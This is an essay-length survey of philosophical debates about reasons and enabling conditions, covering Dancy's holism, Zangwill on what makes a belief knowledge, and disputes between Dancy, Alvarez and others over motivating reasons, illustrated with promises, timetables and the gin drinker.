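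Dancy often illustrates enablers with promises. If a woman has promised to help her neighbour move house, her promise is a reason to help him. It would not be a reason if he had got it out of her by threats. In Dancy's view, the absence of threats enables the promise to count in favour of helping, but is not itself a reason to help. Her ability to help is another enabler. If she can't help, it isn't true that she ought to, but the mere fact that she can do something is no reason to do it.

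These two enablers differ in how many considerations they affect. If he threatened her, the promise stops being a reason, but she may still have other reasons to help, such as his bad back. If she is unable to help, none of these considerations can make it true that she ought to.

Disabling a reason is different from outweighing it. Suppose a woman has promised to help her neighbour move. If her child falls ill that morning, she should stay at home, but the promise still counts for something, and she probably owes her neighbour an apology. If he extracted the promise by threats, it gives her no reason to help, and she doesn't owe him an apology for breaking it.

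Dancy uses these distinctions to defend holism about reasons, the view that a reason in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason on the other side. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), the fact that a remark would be funny is often a reason to make it, but it may be no reason at all if the remark would also be offensive, and an especially good reason if the mood is unduly sombre. Atomists, who reject holism, think that a genuine reason counts the same way wherever it occurs. Dancy does allow for "default" reasons, which he defines as considerations that give a reason "unless something prevents it from being so" (quoted in a review of his book, *Ethics Without Principles. By Jonathan Dancy*).

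### Making an act right without guaranteeing it

If Dancy is correct, the facts that make an act right need not guarantee that it is right. The woman ought to help because she promised, but another woman could make the same promise under threat and have no obligation to keep it. Many philosophers assume instead that if some facts fully explain why an act is right, any other act for which the same facts hold must be right too.

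Dancy argues against this assumption in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Moral Particularism*. He imagines someone who says that a promise is always a reason to do what one promised. We object that a promise to do something immoral gives no reason to do it. The person replies that the real reason is that one promised *and* that the act isn't immoral. We bring up promises made under duress, and the person adds the absence of duress to the reason. This could go on for a long time, but perhaps we eventually run out of objections.

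Dancy thinks the person has by then changed the subject. The long description guarantees that there is a reason somewhere in it, but only the promise counts in favour of the act. The promise together with its enablers is not a further reason. Dancy then asks why a fact should need such a guarantee to be a reason, and says he sees no obvious answer.

Dancy calls the relation between an act's rightness and the features that make it right "resultance", and distinguishes it from supervenience. As Strandberg explains in *Particularism and Supervenience*, Dancy accepts that two acts with exactly the same non-moral features must have the same moral ones, so an act's rightness supervenes on all its non-moral features taken together. But most of these features don't make the act right, and its rightness results only from those that do.

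An act can also fail to be right even when the promise is enabled and counts in its favour, because something else outweighs the promise. On Dancy's view, then, the promise may give no reason to act, or it may give a reason that isn't strong enough.

### Colours and timetables

Dancy's best-known example about belief involves a drug. Something in front of you looks red, which is normally a reason to believe that it is red. But suppose you also believe that a drug you took earlier has swapped the two colours, so that whatever is blue now looks red to you, and the other way round. Then the red look is a reason to believe that the thing is *blue*. According to Dancy, it is no longer any reason to believe that the thing is red, not even one that other reasons outweigh. In ordinary life, then, the absence of such a drug enables the way things look to be a reason for believing that they are that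 way. (Because this drug reverses the reason and doesn't merely remove it, Berker suggests adding "flippers" to Dancy's list.)

Dancy says that nobody ever thought of denying holism about reasons for belief. Berker doubts this, and expects a few epistemologists to say that the red look still favours believing that the thing is red, but that your knowledge of the drug gives you a stronger reason to believe otherwise. This view is hard to accept. An outweighed reason normally makes some difference to how confident you should be. If three witnesses say that a car was blue and a fourth says that it was green, the fourth should make you slightly less sure that it was blue. But the red look doesn't make you less sure that the thing is blue, because the look is your only evidence that the thing is blue.

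Berker also doubts that the example is typical. It is much less clear that any drug could reverse your reasons for believing that 1 + 2 = 3, or that you exist. So the example better supports the claim that *some* reasons for belief depend on enablers than the claim that all do.

Dancy takes favouring to be the same relation for actions and beliefs. In a passage that Schwenkler quotes, he says that values explain why something favours an action, while probability explains why something favours a belief. We can therefore apply his terms to the traveller. The fact that the timetable lists a train at 9.15 favours believing that there is one. The fact that the timetable is current enables this listing to favour the belief. It doesn't itself favour believing in a 9.15 train any more than a 10.40 one, since a current timetable could list any times.

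If a porter says that the sheet is out of date, this disables the traveller's reason. If the porter says that the train leaves at 9.05, this is a contrary reason, and the traveller has to decide which source to trust. Epistemologists make the same contrast between undercutting a reason and outweighing it. If the station staff check the sheet every morning, that is presumably an intensifier.

The distinction doesn't determine *which* fact is the enabler. If the timetable has to be current, the traveller who reads the old one has no reason for his belief, though he seems to have one. If it is enough that posted timetables are mostly right, both travellers have a reason. A similar question arises if we change Dancy's example so that the person has taken the drug without knowing it, rather than *believing* that he has taken it. An internalist will say that the thing's looking red is still a perfectly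 good reason to believe that it is red, while an externalist can say that the drug itself disables that reason.

### Zangwill on what makes a belief knowledge

In *Epistemic/Non-epistemic Dependence* (2017), Zangwill defends a similar distinction for knowledge. He thinks epistemologists were wrong to look for necessary and sufficient conditions for knowledge, because such conditions needn't explain anything. Necessarily, if someone knows that grass is green, then 2 + 2 = 4, but that fact about arithmetic isn't part of what makes her know it. Belonging to the set of all instances of knowledge is both necessary and sufficient for being knowledge, but it doesn't explain why something is knowledge. We should instead ask what a person knows something *in virtue of*, which Zangwill calls the "knowledge-maker".

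In Zangwill's main example, a woman knows that Tom stole a book from the library, partly because she had the experience of seeing someone who looked like Tom steal one. She wouldn't know this if Tom's identical twin had been in the library that day, or if she had taken a hallucinogenic drug. In fact Tom has no twin and she took no drug. These absences are necessary for her knowledge, but Zangwill denies that they are part of what makes it knowledge. Dancy would call them enablers. Zangwill says the same about justification, since what makes a belief justified needn't be enough to justify it when a defeater is present.

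This affects what we can conclude from Gettier cases. Smith's belief about the Ford is justified and true but isn't knowledge. Zangwill points out that the example shows only that justified true belief doesn't guarantee knowledge. Justified true belief could still be all that makes a belief knowledge when nothing interferes, so the usual conclusion, that knowledge must consist of something more, doesn't follow.

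Zangwill does not adopt Dancy's holism. He allows that perceptual experience might always provide some justification, and that lying might always be wrong to some extent. One can therefore accept enablers without thinking that the same consideration can count for something in one case and against it in another.

His first argument is about negative facts. The fact that something is blue is a positive fact, and he thinks only positive facts can make it so. Not being orange is necessary for being blue all over, but it isn't part of what makes a thing blue. Numbers, for example, are none of the other colours, but they aren't blue. Knowing something also seems to be a positive fact, while the absence of a drug or a twin is a negative one.

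Zangwill denies that the absence of defeaters is part of what makes a person know something, on the ground that it is negative. He admits that this argument excludes too much. People sometimes know negative facts, for example that there is no milk in the fridge, and he thinks that the fact a person knows is always part of what makes her know it. In these cases, then, a negative fact is part of what makes her know. He considers saying that knowledge of a negative fact is partly positive and partly negative, but concedes that he would then lose his original ground for excluding the absence of defeaters.

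Zangwill turns next to how people explain knowledge. We often say that someone knows what happened because she saw it, but hardly ever that she knows because she took no drugs or because nobody's twin was in the library. He argues that if these absences were knowledge-makers, we should expect people to cite them on their own, as they cite seeing.

We do sometimes explain knowledge by the absence of defeaters. Suppose a woman is looking at a barn in the middle of a cluster of real barns, in a countryside otherwise full of fake ones. We might explain her knowledge by saying that nothing defeats it there, as something would almost everywhere else. Zangwill concedes that we might say this, but still finds it intuitive that her perception is what makes her know. A more serious difficulty is that we rarely mention a person's belief, or the fact known, when we explain her knowledge, yet Zangwill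 counts both as knowledge-makers. He says that they are too obvious to mention, but then has to admit that the absence of defeaters might also be an obvious knowledge-maker.

To separate them, he uses Dancy's idea of counting in favour, which he takes to involve at least raising the probability of knowledge. Believing something makes it more likely that one knows it, and so does its being true. But the number 7 hasn't taken any drugs, and that doesn't make it at all likely to know anything.

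The test isn't fair. The fact that Tom stole the book doesn't make it more likely that the number 7 knows about the theft, so by this standard that fact isn't a knowledge-maker either. If we consider only people, the fact does make knowledge more likely. But so does the absence of a drug, since people who haven't taken hallucinogens know more about what is in front of them than people who have.

Zangwill's last argument is about mechanisms, the intermediate processes by which one thing usually causes another. The theft leads to the woman's belief through light, her eyes and her memory, but there is no mechanism by which the non-existence of Tom's twin contributes to it. Zangwill accepts that absences can be causes, as when a swimmer drowns because a lifeguard did nothing. He also accepts, following Jonathan Schaffer, that a mechanism can have negative parts, as the trigger of a gun does.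 But he finds it incomprehensible that a mechanism made *entirely* of absences could connect one positive fact with another. There would also have to be far too many of these absences, because countless things could have defeated the woman's knowledge and didn't.

This argument also deals better with the missing milk. Zangwill thinks we know negative facts by inferring them from positive ones, as when we see that something is red and conclude that it isn't blue. The mechanism then works through the positive fact.

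This is his most convincing argument, but it works better for perception than for reasons in general. Dancy thinks that a promise makes it right to carry boxes, but there is no obvious mechanism by which it does so. And if mechanisms can have negative parts, a critic can say that the absence of a drug is part of the mechanism of seeing.

A critic might also point out that if a drug keeps one person from knowing something that another person knows, the drug explains the difference between them. Zangwill replies that explaining the difference isn't the same as explaining the knowledge. If one man is seven feet tall and another is five feet tall, their heights together explain why the first is taller, but the second man's height isn't part of what makes the first man seven feet tall.

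### Whether the complete reason includes the enablers

Several philosophers think that what Dancy calls the reason is only part of it. On their view, the woman's full reason for helping her neighbour is that she promised freely, is able to help, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes views of this kind to Jonathan Bennett, Roger Crisp, Brad Hooker and Joseph Raz. If they are right, the full reason may count the same way wherever it occurs, and Dancy's examples no longer support holism.

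Tsu (2018), in *Reason Holism, Individuation and Embeddedness*, lists Raz, Crisp and Hooker as atomists, but notes that Crisp and Hooker accept that the force of *non-moral* considerations can vary from case to case, as holists say. Crisp thinks that invariant reasons come from the virtues, so that an action's being honest or generous always counts in its favour. Dancy replies that wiping a torturer's brow may be considerate, but that this is no reason to do it.

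Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, offers a more general argument. He thinks that an analogy between justifying an action and explaining an event leads to an atomistic conception of a reason. A complete explanation of an event would include everything needed to bring it about, and a complete justification of the woman's action would likewise include the absence of threats. Crisp also objects that the reasons in Dancy's examples aren't ultimate. Perhaps the promise matters only because of something more basic, which always counts in the same way. He finds it hard to deny, for instance, that causing suffering to a non-rational being always counts against an action.

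Strandberg adds two considerations in favour of larger reasons. First, the absence of threats explains why the woman ought to help just as much as the promise does, in the sense that neither is enough without the other. Second, if someone asks why she ought to help, "She promised to, and she's able to" is a good answer. It seems to be a fuller version of "She promised to", not an answer to a different question.

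One of Dancy's replies appeals to how people feel when they break a promise they were tricked into making. They often feel some compunction, even though they realise the promise doesn't play its normal role. Dancy thinks this would be odd if the reason were that one *freely* promised, because no part of the situation would then even look like a reason. Strandberg objects that Dancy can't easily explain the compunction either, since on Dancy's view such a promise isn't a reason. Dancy could say that people are responding to something that is usually a reason, but an atomist could say they are responding to a large part of one. The example doesn't seem to favour either side.

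Another reply is that if we add enablers to the reason, and then whatever enables them, we will have to include nearly every feature of the action. The resulting "reason" would be useless to anyone deciding what to do. Berker isn't convinced, because he struggles to think of more than three or four candidates in any of Dancy's cases. Dancy can still say that the list isn't guaranteed to end. But as Berker notes, this shows at most that reasons don't *have* to be invariant, not that none of them are.

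Dancy also denies that a reason and an enabler always combine to form a larger reason, a claim he calls the "agglomerative principle". Berker points out that Dancy's opponents don't need this principle, because they deny that the promise was a reason and the absence of threats an enabler.

The weight of reasons gives Dancy a better argument. Campbell Brown's *The Composition of Reasons* (2013) defends the view that several reasons combine by forming a larger reason, which can weigh more than any of them alone. If the woman has promised to help the neighbour and he also has a bad back, she has more reason to help than the promise alone gives her. But adding that he didn't threaten her gives her no more reason than an ordinary promise does. So even if we include the absence of threats in a larger reason, it doesn't contribute to that reason as the bad back does, and we still need a word for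 what it contributes.

The Stanford entry credits Anthony Price with raising a further difficulty for the atomists. Very large reasons would seldom recur, and people might turn out not to act for reasons at all. The woman carries the boxes because she promised, and she probably hasn't thought about whether anyone threatened her.

Strandberg offers a compromise. Enablers might not be part of a person's reason, since people don't normally consider them when they deliberate, but they might still be part of what makes the action right. Dancy assumes that whatever belongs to one belongs to the other. Strandberg illustrates how the two can differ with the view that people have reason to do only what they desire to do. On this view, the desire must be present for anything to be a reason, but it needn't itself be one. But if someone holds that an action is right when the agent desires to do it, we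 would naturally say that the desire is what makes it right.

The compromise seems sensible because we use "reason" both for the considerations a person can base a belief or action on and for whatever fully explains why an action is right. Dancy's promise is a good candidate for a reason in the first sense, and the atomists' longer description is a better candidate in the second. But this means Dancy can't settle what makes a belief or action justified just by pointing out what a person would give as her reason.

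Accepting the distinction doesn't commit anyone to Dancy's hostility to moral principles either. Hooker (2013) reports in his *Introduction* to a collection of essays on Dancy that Stephen Darwall accepts both holism and enablers but still argues for general principles, because he thinks we can hold people accountable only for breaking rules they could have known.

### Oxygen and the struck match

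If someone asks why a match caught fire, we say that somebody struck it. We don't mention the oxygen, though the match wouldn't have lit without it. We leave it out because everyone takes it for granted, and few people would conclude that oxygen makes a special kind of contribution to fires. If the match had lit in a laboratory that was supposed to be free of oxygen, we would mention the oxygen first. Perhaps reasons and enablers also differ only in whether they are worth mentioning.

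Strandberg develops this suggestion. Suppose a woman is good because she is considerate, but wouldn't be good if she were cruel. Dancy treats her not being cruel as an enabler. Strandberg thinks we single out her being considerate because we presume people aren't cruel but don't presume they are considerate. Apart from what we presume, the two facts have the same status, since each is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together are sufficient for her being good.

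To test this, he imagines a society in which people are usually forced to make promises. When someone there makes a promise freely, it stands out. People may well say that she ought to keep her promise because she made it freely, even though her act has exactly the same features as a similar act in our society.

Strandberg's account also explains why many of the enablers in Dancy's examples are negative, because we tend to presume that things lack a feature unless we have heard otherwise. Dancy also admits that he doesn't know how to draw the line between enablers and the features that make an act right, as we should expect if the line moves with the context.

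Even so, one difference between a reason and an enabler doesn't depend on what anyone presumes. A promise to help on Saturday favours helping on Saturday, whereas the absence of threats favours no particular action and would equally have enabled a promise to stay away. Similarly, the timetable's listing favours believing that there is a 9.15 train, while the fact that the timetable is current would have supported any other listed time just as well. This is true in Strandberg's society, and would be true even in a country where most timetables were out of date and travellers always asked about the date first.

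A fact can apparently be both a reason and an enabler. In the example of the funny remark, the Stanford entry treats the fact that the audience will appreciate it as an enabler. But the fact that people will enjoy a remark seems to be a reason to make it, whether or not that fact also enables the humour to be a reason.

Enablers are also hard to define exactly. Dancy often explains them by what would happen without them. For example, if there had been threats, the promise would not have been a reason. Berker thinks Dancy should know better, because a main theme of Dancy's own work is that we can't define reasons this way, and the same applies to enablers. Berker has also argued that "counting in favour" becomes an empty metaphor if, as Dancy believes, there is no finite way to state how reasons combine to make an action right or wrong. This second objection applies to Dancy's wider theory,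 so someone who thinks reasons combine in an orderly way can avoid it and still keep the distinction between reasons and enablers.

### Whether experience fits either role

Epistemologists often say that experience is either evidence for a belief or merely enables a person to have it. Seeing red things, for example, may enable someone to understand the word "red" without being her evidence that all red things are coloured. Timothy Williamson argues in *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007) that experience can do more than enable a belief without being evidence for it. Someone may judge, just by picturing it, that two marks nine inches apart would be at least nineteen centimetres apart. She relies on a skill in judging distances that she gained from years of looking at things, rather than converting one unit into the other. This experience has done more than teach her what the words mean, since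 a person could understand both units and be bad at picturing them. But it isn't her evidence, because she isn't drawing a conclusion from remembered measurements.

Williamson uses "enabling" more narrowly here than Dancy does. For Williamson, an enabler allows a person to grasp a thought, while for Dancy it allows one thing to be a reason for another. Dancy can say that the woman's skill enables the way she pictures the marks to be a reason for her belief, and that further practice would intensify this reason. So Williamson's example doesn't refute Dancy's distinction, but it counts against assuming that everything that helps justify a belief is either a reason for it or a mere precondition of thinking it.

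Perceptual experience is difficult to classify for another reason. Dancy's drug example treats the fact that something *looks* red as the reason for believing that it is red. Sylvan and Sosa, in *The Place of Reasons in Epistemology*, prefer to say that reasons are facts, or apparent facts, and that mental states "provide" reasons but are not themselves reasons. On this view, when a woman sees a red cup, her reason can be that the cup is red, and her experience puts her in possession of that reason. They acknowledge that the difference is partly verbal, because people who call the experience itself a reason can restate Sylvan and Sosa's claims in their own terms.

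Sylvan and Sosa argue that having the right experience isn't enough to give someone a reason for belief. Fred has sixteen floaters, small drifting specks, in his visual field. He can't reliably count more than four at a glance, but he thinks he's a genius at it, and by luck he feels drawn to the answer sixteen. The fact that there are sixteen is present in his experience, yet it doesn't seem to give him a serious reason to believe it. A woman who really could take in such a number at a glance would have that reason. She has a competence that Fred lacks, though she doesn't cite it or infer anything from it. In Dancy's terms, the competence looks like an enabler, and it needn't be one that she could discover by reflection, since Fred is just as confident that he has it.

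## Motivating reasons and the states that let them motivate

A woman carries her neighbour's boxes because she promised to. If she thinks about reasons at all, she thinks about the promise, not about her belief that she made it. But she wouldn't be carrying the boxes if she had forgotten the promise, so her belief plays some role. Philosophers disagree about whether the belief is her reason or only a condition that lets the promise be her reason.

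### Three questions about reasons

We can ask what reason there is for someone to do something, what their own reason for doing it is, and why they do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses Othello to show that the answers can all differ. Othello kills Desdemona because Iago has persuaded him that she has been unfaithful. She hasn't, so there is no reason to kill her, even if infidelity could ever be one. The consideration Othello acts on is that she has been unfaithful, but the fact that he *believes* this seems to be what explains the killing.

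What explains an action can differ from the agent's reason for doing it, even when nobody is mistaken. In *Reasons for action, acting for reasons, and rationality*, Alvarez (2018) describes Ada, who goes into college on a Saturday because there is an important lecture. The fact that she knows about the lecture explains why she goes, but her reason for going is that there is a lecture.

The same distinctions apply to beliefs. In Neta's *Basing Is Conjuring*, So-Hyun sees a hairless dog and believes it is a Chinese Crested because she remembers what the breed looks like. She noticed the dog only because her friend Adede pointed at it and named the breed. So-Hyun has good evidence that Adede is trustworthy about dogs, but doesn't trust her. Adede's remark is a reason for So-Hyun to believe the dog is a Chinese Crested, and part of why she believes it, but not the reason *for which* she believes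 it.

Philosophers use "motivating reason" in two ways, which makes some disagreements look larger than they are. Dancy and many others use it for the consideration a person acts on. Hieronymi (2011) points out in *Reasons for Action* that Michael Smith uses it for the psychological facts that explain the action. Someone who says that Othello's motivating reason was a fact about his mind may therefore agree with someone who says it was Desdemona's supposed infidelity.

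### The case for psychologism

Psychologism is the view that the reasons for which people act are mental states, or facts about mental states. According to the Stanford entry, it was the dominant view until about 2000 and is now a minority one. Its main source is Donald Davidson's paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). Many philosophers at the time thought that reasons couldn't be causes, and *Reasons, actions, and the will* gives Davidson most of the credit for changing their minds.

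*Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* (Speaks 2004) sets out the theory in two parts. First, a person's reason for an action consists of a "pro-attitude" towards actions of some kind, such as a desire to perform one, and a belief that this action is of that kind. Second, this attitude and belief together cause the action. Suppose a man turns on a light and unknowingly alerts a burglar by doing so. He turns on the light intentionally, because he wanted to and knew he was doing it, but he doesn't alert the burglar intentionally, because he neither wanted to nor knew he was doing it.

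Davidson's argument for the second part is that a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, but not for that reason. For example, a man who hoovers early in the morning may know both that he won't have time later and that the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. Both seem to him to favour hoovering now, but he may act on only one. Davidson asks what makes it true that he hoovers *because* of that one, and thinks the only good answer is that it causes him to hoover.

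The right belief and desire can also cause an action in the wrong way. Davidson imagines a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows that he could do this by letting go. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His belief and desire caused him to let go, but he didn't do so intentionally. Defenders of a causal theory therefore have to specify the right way, which has proved difficult.

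Even if reasons must be causes in some sense, it doesn't follow that they are mental states. Stout (2004), in *Internalising Practical Reasons*, notes that the distance between two bodies helps to explain causally how strongly gravity pulls them together, although the distance itself doesn't pull anything. Similarly, the fact that a shop sells milk might help to explain causally why someone goes there.

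False beliefs provide a more direct argument for psychologism. As Williams noted about the petrol drinker, we seem to explain the drinking in the same way whether the belief behind it is true or false. *Psychologism, Practical Reason and the Possibility of Error* formulates this as a general principle about explaining actions, and argues that the standard argument based on it fails. That argument runs roughly as follows:

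1. The petrol drinker doesn't drink because there is gin in his glass, since there isn't any. He drinks because he believes that there is.
2. Whether a belief is true makes no difference to the form of the explanation. So the other drinker, whose glass does hold gin, also drinks because he believes that there is gin in it.
3. A person's reason for acting is whatever explains the action.
4. So each drinker's reason is his belief, or the fact that he has it.

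Dancy at first rejected step 1, while Alvarez rejects step 3. Some philosophers also question step 2 because they think that acting on a fact one knows is different from acting on a mistake.

### Dancy's alternative

In *Practical Reality* (2000), Dancy holds that a person acts in the light of *what* he believes, not in the light of his believing it. On this view, both drinkers drink for the reason that there is gin in the glass. They must believe this for it to move them, but Dancy suggests that believing it may be only an enabling condition for the explanation, just as the absence of threats enables a promise to be a reason. According to Stout, Dancy has no argument against this suggestion but prefers to read "He drinks because he believes it is gin" as "He drinks because it is gin, as he believes", where "as he believes" is a comment on the reason and not part of it.

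The simplest argument for the view comes from how people deliberate. Othello wonders what Desdemona has done, not what he believes. Alvarez adds that psychologism makes his despair at the end of the play puzzling. He despairs because he discovers that what moved him to kill her was false, but it is still true that he believed it.

People sometimes act on facts about their own minds. Someone who finds himself believing that light bulbs are spying on him has a reason to see a psychiatrist, whether or not they are. Dancy's example is a climber who believes that a cliff is crumbling and avoids it because he knows that this belief will make him nervous and more likely to fall. He would have the same reason to keep off if the cliff were solid. But most climbers who avoid a crumbling cliff do so because it is crumbling. A psychologist about reasons has trouble distinguishing these cases, because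 he has to say that every such climber acts on the kind of reason that only the nervous one has.

Hieronymi points out another odd consequence of the idea that beliefs themselves count in favour of acting. If they did, making our beliefs more accurate wouldn't improve our information about what we have reason to do. But someone who sniffs his glass before drinking seems to be improving his information in this way. Similarly, Stout imagines a football referee who blows the final whistle after 85 minutes because he thinks 90 have passed. If the rule were to blow the whistle when the referee *believes* 90 minutes have passed, he would have followed it.

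Dancy's best-known argument is that it must be possible to act for a good reason. A review of the book, *Practical Reality [Book Review]*, treats this as its central thought. We can put the argument like this:

1. People can act for good reasons, so a motivating reason must be the sort of thing that can favour an action.
2. What favours an action is something that is the case, such as the fact that one promised.
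3. A mental state isn't something that is the case.
4. So motivating reasons aren't mental states.

A defender of psychologism can reply that motivating reasons are *facts* about mental states, such as the fact that the woman believes she promised. Facts can favour actions, so this avoids the contradiction. But the woman's promise, rather than her belief that she made it, favours carrying the boxes. On the amended view, she would still not be acting for the reason that makes her action right, and people could do so only in unusual cases like that of the nervous climber.

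Premise 1 depends on what "motivating reason" means. Hieronymi observes that if it means the consideration a person acts on, everyone can accept the premise, including people who think mental states explain actions. If it means whatever explains the action, the premise assumes much of what Dancy wants to prove. Dancy has a good argument that the promise is the woman's reason for carrying the boxes, but not yet a good argument that the promise, rather than her belief in it, explains why she carries them.

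Susanne Mantel has a different reply, which the Stanford entry discusses. She thinks that motivating reasons can be mental states as long as their *contents* correspond to good reasons. The woman acts for a good reason because she acts on the belief that she promised, and the promise is a good reason. Dancy had already considered a view of this kind and objected that it assumes the idea of a good motivating reason without showing that the idea makes sense. This seems too harsh, because the proposal does specify when someone acts for a good reason. But it also treats the content as what justifies the action, which is most of what Dancy wanted.

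Some philosophers are still uneasy about explaining actions by psychology alone. In 1986, Thomas Nagel worried that if we can explain actions only by connecting them with beliefs and desires, without considering whether there was any good reason to act, then "we don't really act for reasons at all". Stout makes a similar complaint about Smith's view. On that view, good reasons produce beliefs and intentions, which then cause the body to move, so reason plays a role only before the person acts. A defender of Smith could answer that beliefs keep guiding an action while it goes on. For example, the woman's belief about which boxes she promised to move continues to affect what she picks up.

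### Desires

Davidson's pair of states also includes a desire, and we can ask the same question about it. Nagel's *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) distinguishes desires that come over us, such as hunger, from desires we have because we recognise a reason. Suppose a man learns that his friend is in hospital, and so he wants to visit her. He wants to go because she is ill, not because he already had a desire to visit hospitals and her illness gave him an opportunity to satisfy it.

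Nagel accepts that whenever someone acts intentionally, we can truly say that he wanted to do what he did. But this may be true only because he was moved to do it, not because a separate desire had to come first. If the friend's illness explains both why the man wants to visit and why he visits, we don't need to add his desire to his reason. Similarly, when someone infers that the ground is wet from the facts that it is raining and that rain makes the ground wet, we can say that she accepts a rule of logic, but that doesn't make the rule a third premise.

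A follower of Hume will reply that the friend's illness moves the man only because he already cares about her, and that caring is a kind of desire. Nagel's argument doesn't rule this out. It shows only that the desire to visit, which he must have if he goes intentionally, isn't evidence of an earlier one.

Dancy goes further than Nagel, holding that a desire is never part of what motivates a person. To want to do something is to be motivated to do it, and people want things for reasons just as they do things for reasons. This makes the parallel with belief imperfect. The man has to believe that his friend is ill before her illness can move him, so it is natural to call his belief an enabler. If his wanting to visit her is just his being moved by her illness, it looks more like a result than a condition. Caring about her is a better candidate for an enabling state.

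Desires that don't result from recognising reasons are harder for Dancy. The two drinkers, for example, probably like gin for no reason. But their desire still need not be part of what they act on. The Stanford entry describes Mark Schroeder's example of Ronnie, who likes dancing. The fact that there will be dancing at a party is a reason for Ronnie to go because going would help him do something he wants to do. Schroeder treats the desire as a background condition of the reason. He thinks all reasons depend on desires, so someone can accept Hume's general picture and still agree with Dancy that Ronnie acts on the fact about the party.

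A bare urge can also seem to give no reason. Warren Quinn imagined a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he finds turned off, though he sees nothing good about doing so. We can predict what he will do, but he doesn't seem to do it for a reason.

### Whether a falsehood can explain an action

The main objection to Dancy is that if the petrol drinker's reason was that there was gin in the glass, and his reason explains why he drank, then something false explains something that happened. Most philosophers think explanation is *factive*, meaning that an explanation is correct only if what it cites is true. For example, a bridge can't have collapsed because of a structural flaw if it had no flaw.

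In *Practical Reality*, Dancy accepted the consequence and denied that all explanation is factive. He thought that we can explain an action by stating the consideration the person acted on, even if that consideration was false. He also denied that such explanations are causal, which makes his view a little easier to accept because it doesn't require falsehoods to cause actions.

Stout calls this "an extraordinary view". He thinks it sounds plausible only because Dancy moves from *the* reason someone did something to *his* reason for doing it. It sounds odd to say that *the* reason the referee blew the whistle was that 90 minutes had passed, although they hadn't, but much better to say that this was *his* reason. Stout suggests that this is because "his reason" can mean what he took the reason to be. Others find even the "his reason" version contradictory. In 1975 Peter Unger said it was contradictory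 to say that a man's reason was that the store was going to close, though it wasn't going to.

Dancy changed his mind in 2014. He now says that what explains the drinking is that the man drank *for the reason that* there was gin in the glass, and that this can be true even if there was no gin. Constantine Sandis makes much the same proposal. In Hooker's summary, the reasons people act on are considerations outside the mind, but what explains an action is the whole fact that someone did it for a certain reason. This removes the original difficulty. Similarly, if a man takes an umbrella because his wife told him that it was raining, her telling him explains what he did even if it was dry. But Alvarez still finds it paradoxical to say that Othello killed Desdemona for the reason that she had been unfaithful, when she hadn't been.

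Alvarez's own solution is to separate what motivates a person from what explains the action. On her view, all reasons are facts. The fact that the petrol drinker believes there is gin in the glass explains why he drinks, but what motivates him is the supposed fact that there is gin in it. Since there is no such fact, this is only an *apparent* reason, something he mistakes for a reason. The gin drinker acts on a real reason. The argument for psychologism then fails at step 3, and nobody has to say that a falsehood explains anything.

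Alvarez uses a comparison with evidence to argue that the petrol drinker acts for no reason, even though he isn't acting on a whim. Suppose that the police arrest a man because a witness reported seeing him near the scene of a crime, and it turns out that the witness saw someone else. The police didn't arrest him arbitrarily, but they had no evidence against him, not even weak evidence.

Juan Comesaña and Matthew McGrath raise a stronger objection, based on their own version of the two drinkers. The men are equally rational to reach for their glasses. If acting rationally requires acting for reasons that make the action reasonable, both men must have such reasons, and so a falsehood can be a reason. Alvarez first considers the reply that the drinkers share some real reasons, such as the fact that the bartender said each glass held gin. Comesaña and McGrath answer that the gin drinker would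 then have one more reason than the petrol drinker, which would implausibly make him more rational. Alvarez doubts that this follows, and also rejects the principle behind the objection. She thinks someone can act rationally by responding to apparent reasons, if it is reasonable to hold the beliefs involved.

The dispute between Dancy and Alvarez may be partly about words. They agree about what each drinker believes, what each takes to favour drinking, and that only one drinker is right. They disagree about whether to call the other drinker's mistake a reason. Alvarez thinks the choice matters because only facts can favour actions, and if falsehoods could be motivating reasons, "reason" would be ambiguous between two sorts of thing. The Stanford entry suggests that whether a falsehood can be a reason depends on what is essential to reasons, since a falsehood can be a premise in someone's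 reasoning but can't make an action right.

John McDowell accepts much of Dancy's view but thinks it requires too little of the agent. Hooker reports that in McDowell's ideal case, a person acts in the light of a fact that she *knows* rather than merely believes. On this view we needn't explain the two drinkers' actions in the same way, because only one of them could be acting on a known fact. John Hyman defends a similar requirement with the example of someone who bets on a horse because of a hunch that it will win. Even if the horse wins, the gambler was lucky rather than guided by the fact that it would win.

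The requirement would also affect a gin drinker who is right by luck. If the bartender had filled every other glass with petrol, the drinker presumably wouldn't know that his own glass held gin, even though his belief would be true and reasonable. Dustin Locke doubts that such luck matters. He describes a man who drives towards a real barn in countryside full of fake ones. Most philosophers think the man doesn't know that it is a barn, but Locke argues that the fact that it is one can still guide him. If Locke is right, being guided by a fact doesn't require knowledge, though it does require more than a lucky hunch.

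### What beliefs are based on

The traveller believes that his train leaves at 9.15. He would say that his reason is that the timetable lists that time, but psychologists about reasons would say that his reason is his *believing* that the timetable lists it, or his experience of seeing it listed. Turri, in *The Ontology of Epistemic Reasons*, argues that the reasons on which we base beliefs are always mental states.

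One of Turri's arguments starts from the familiar claim that a deceived thinker believes what she does for the same reasons as her undeceived counterpart. If reasons were facts about the world, this couldn't be true, because the facts differ between the two cases. Turri adds a more ordinary case. Dick believes that Iraq is a threat to the United States because he thinks the intelligence reports say it has nuclear weapons. He has misread the reports, which say that it doesn't. Dick can't be basing his belief on the fact that the reports say Iraq has these weapons, because there is no such fact, but it seems obvious that he has a reason. Dancy could say that Dick's reason is that the reports say so, as he understands them. Turri regards this as a convoluted way of admitting that reasons are mental.

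We can apply Alvarez's answer about actions here too and say that Dick has an apparent reason. Dancy can say that Dick's reason is the false proposition he believes. Turri has two further objections to the view that reasons are propositions, whether true or false.

The first problem is circularity. When a woman sees a rectangular surface in front of her and believes that there is one, the proposition she believes is also the content of her experience. If that content is her reason, she believes that there is a rectangular surface because there is a rectangular surface. That looks circular, yet there is nothing circular about believing what one sees. Turri avoids the problem by saying that her reason is the experience itself. An opponent could reply that her reason is how the surface *looks*, though people seldom think about how things look when they form beliefs about what they see.

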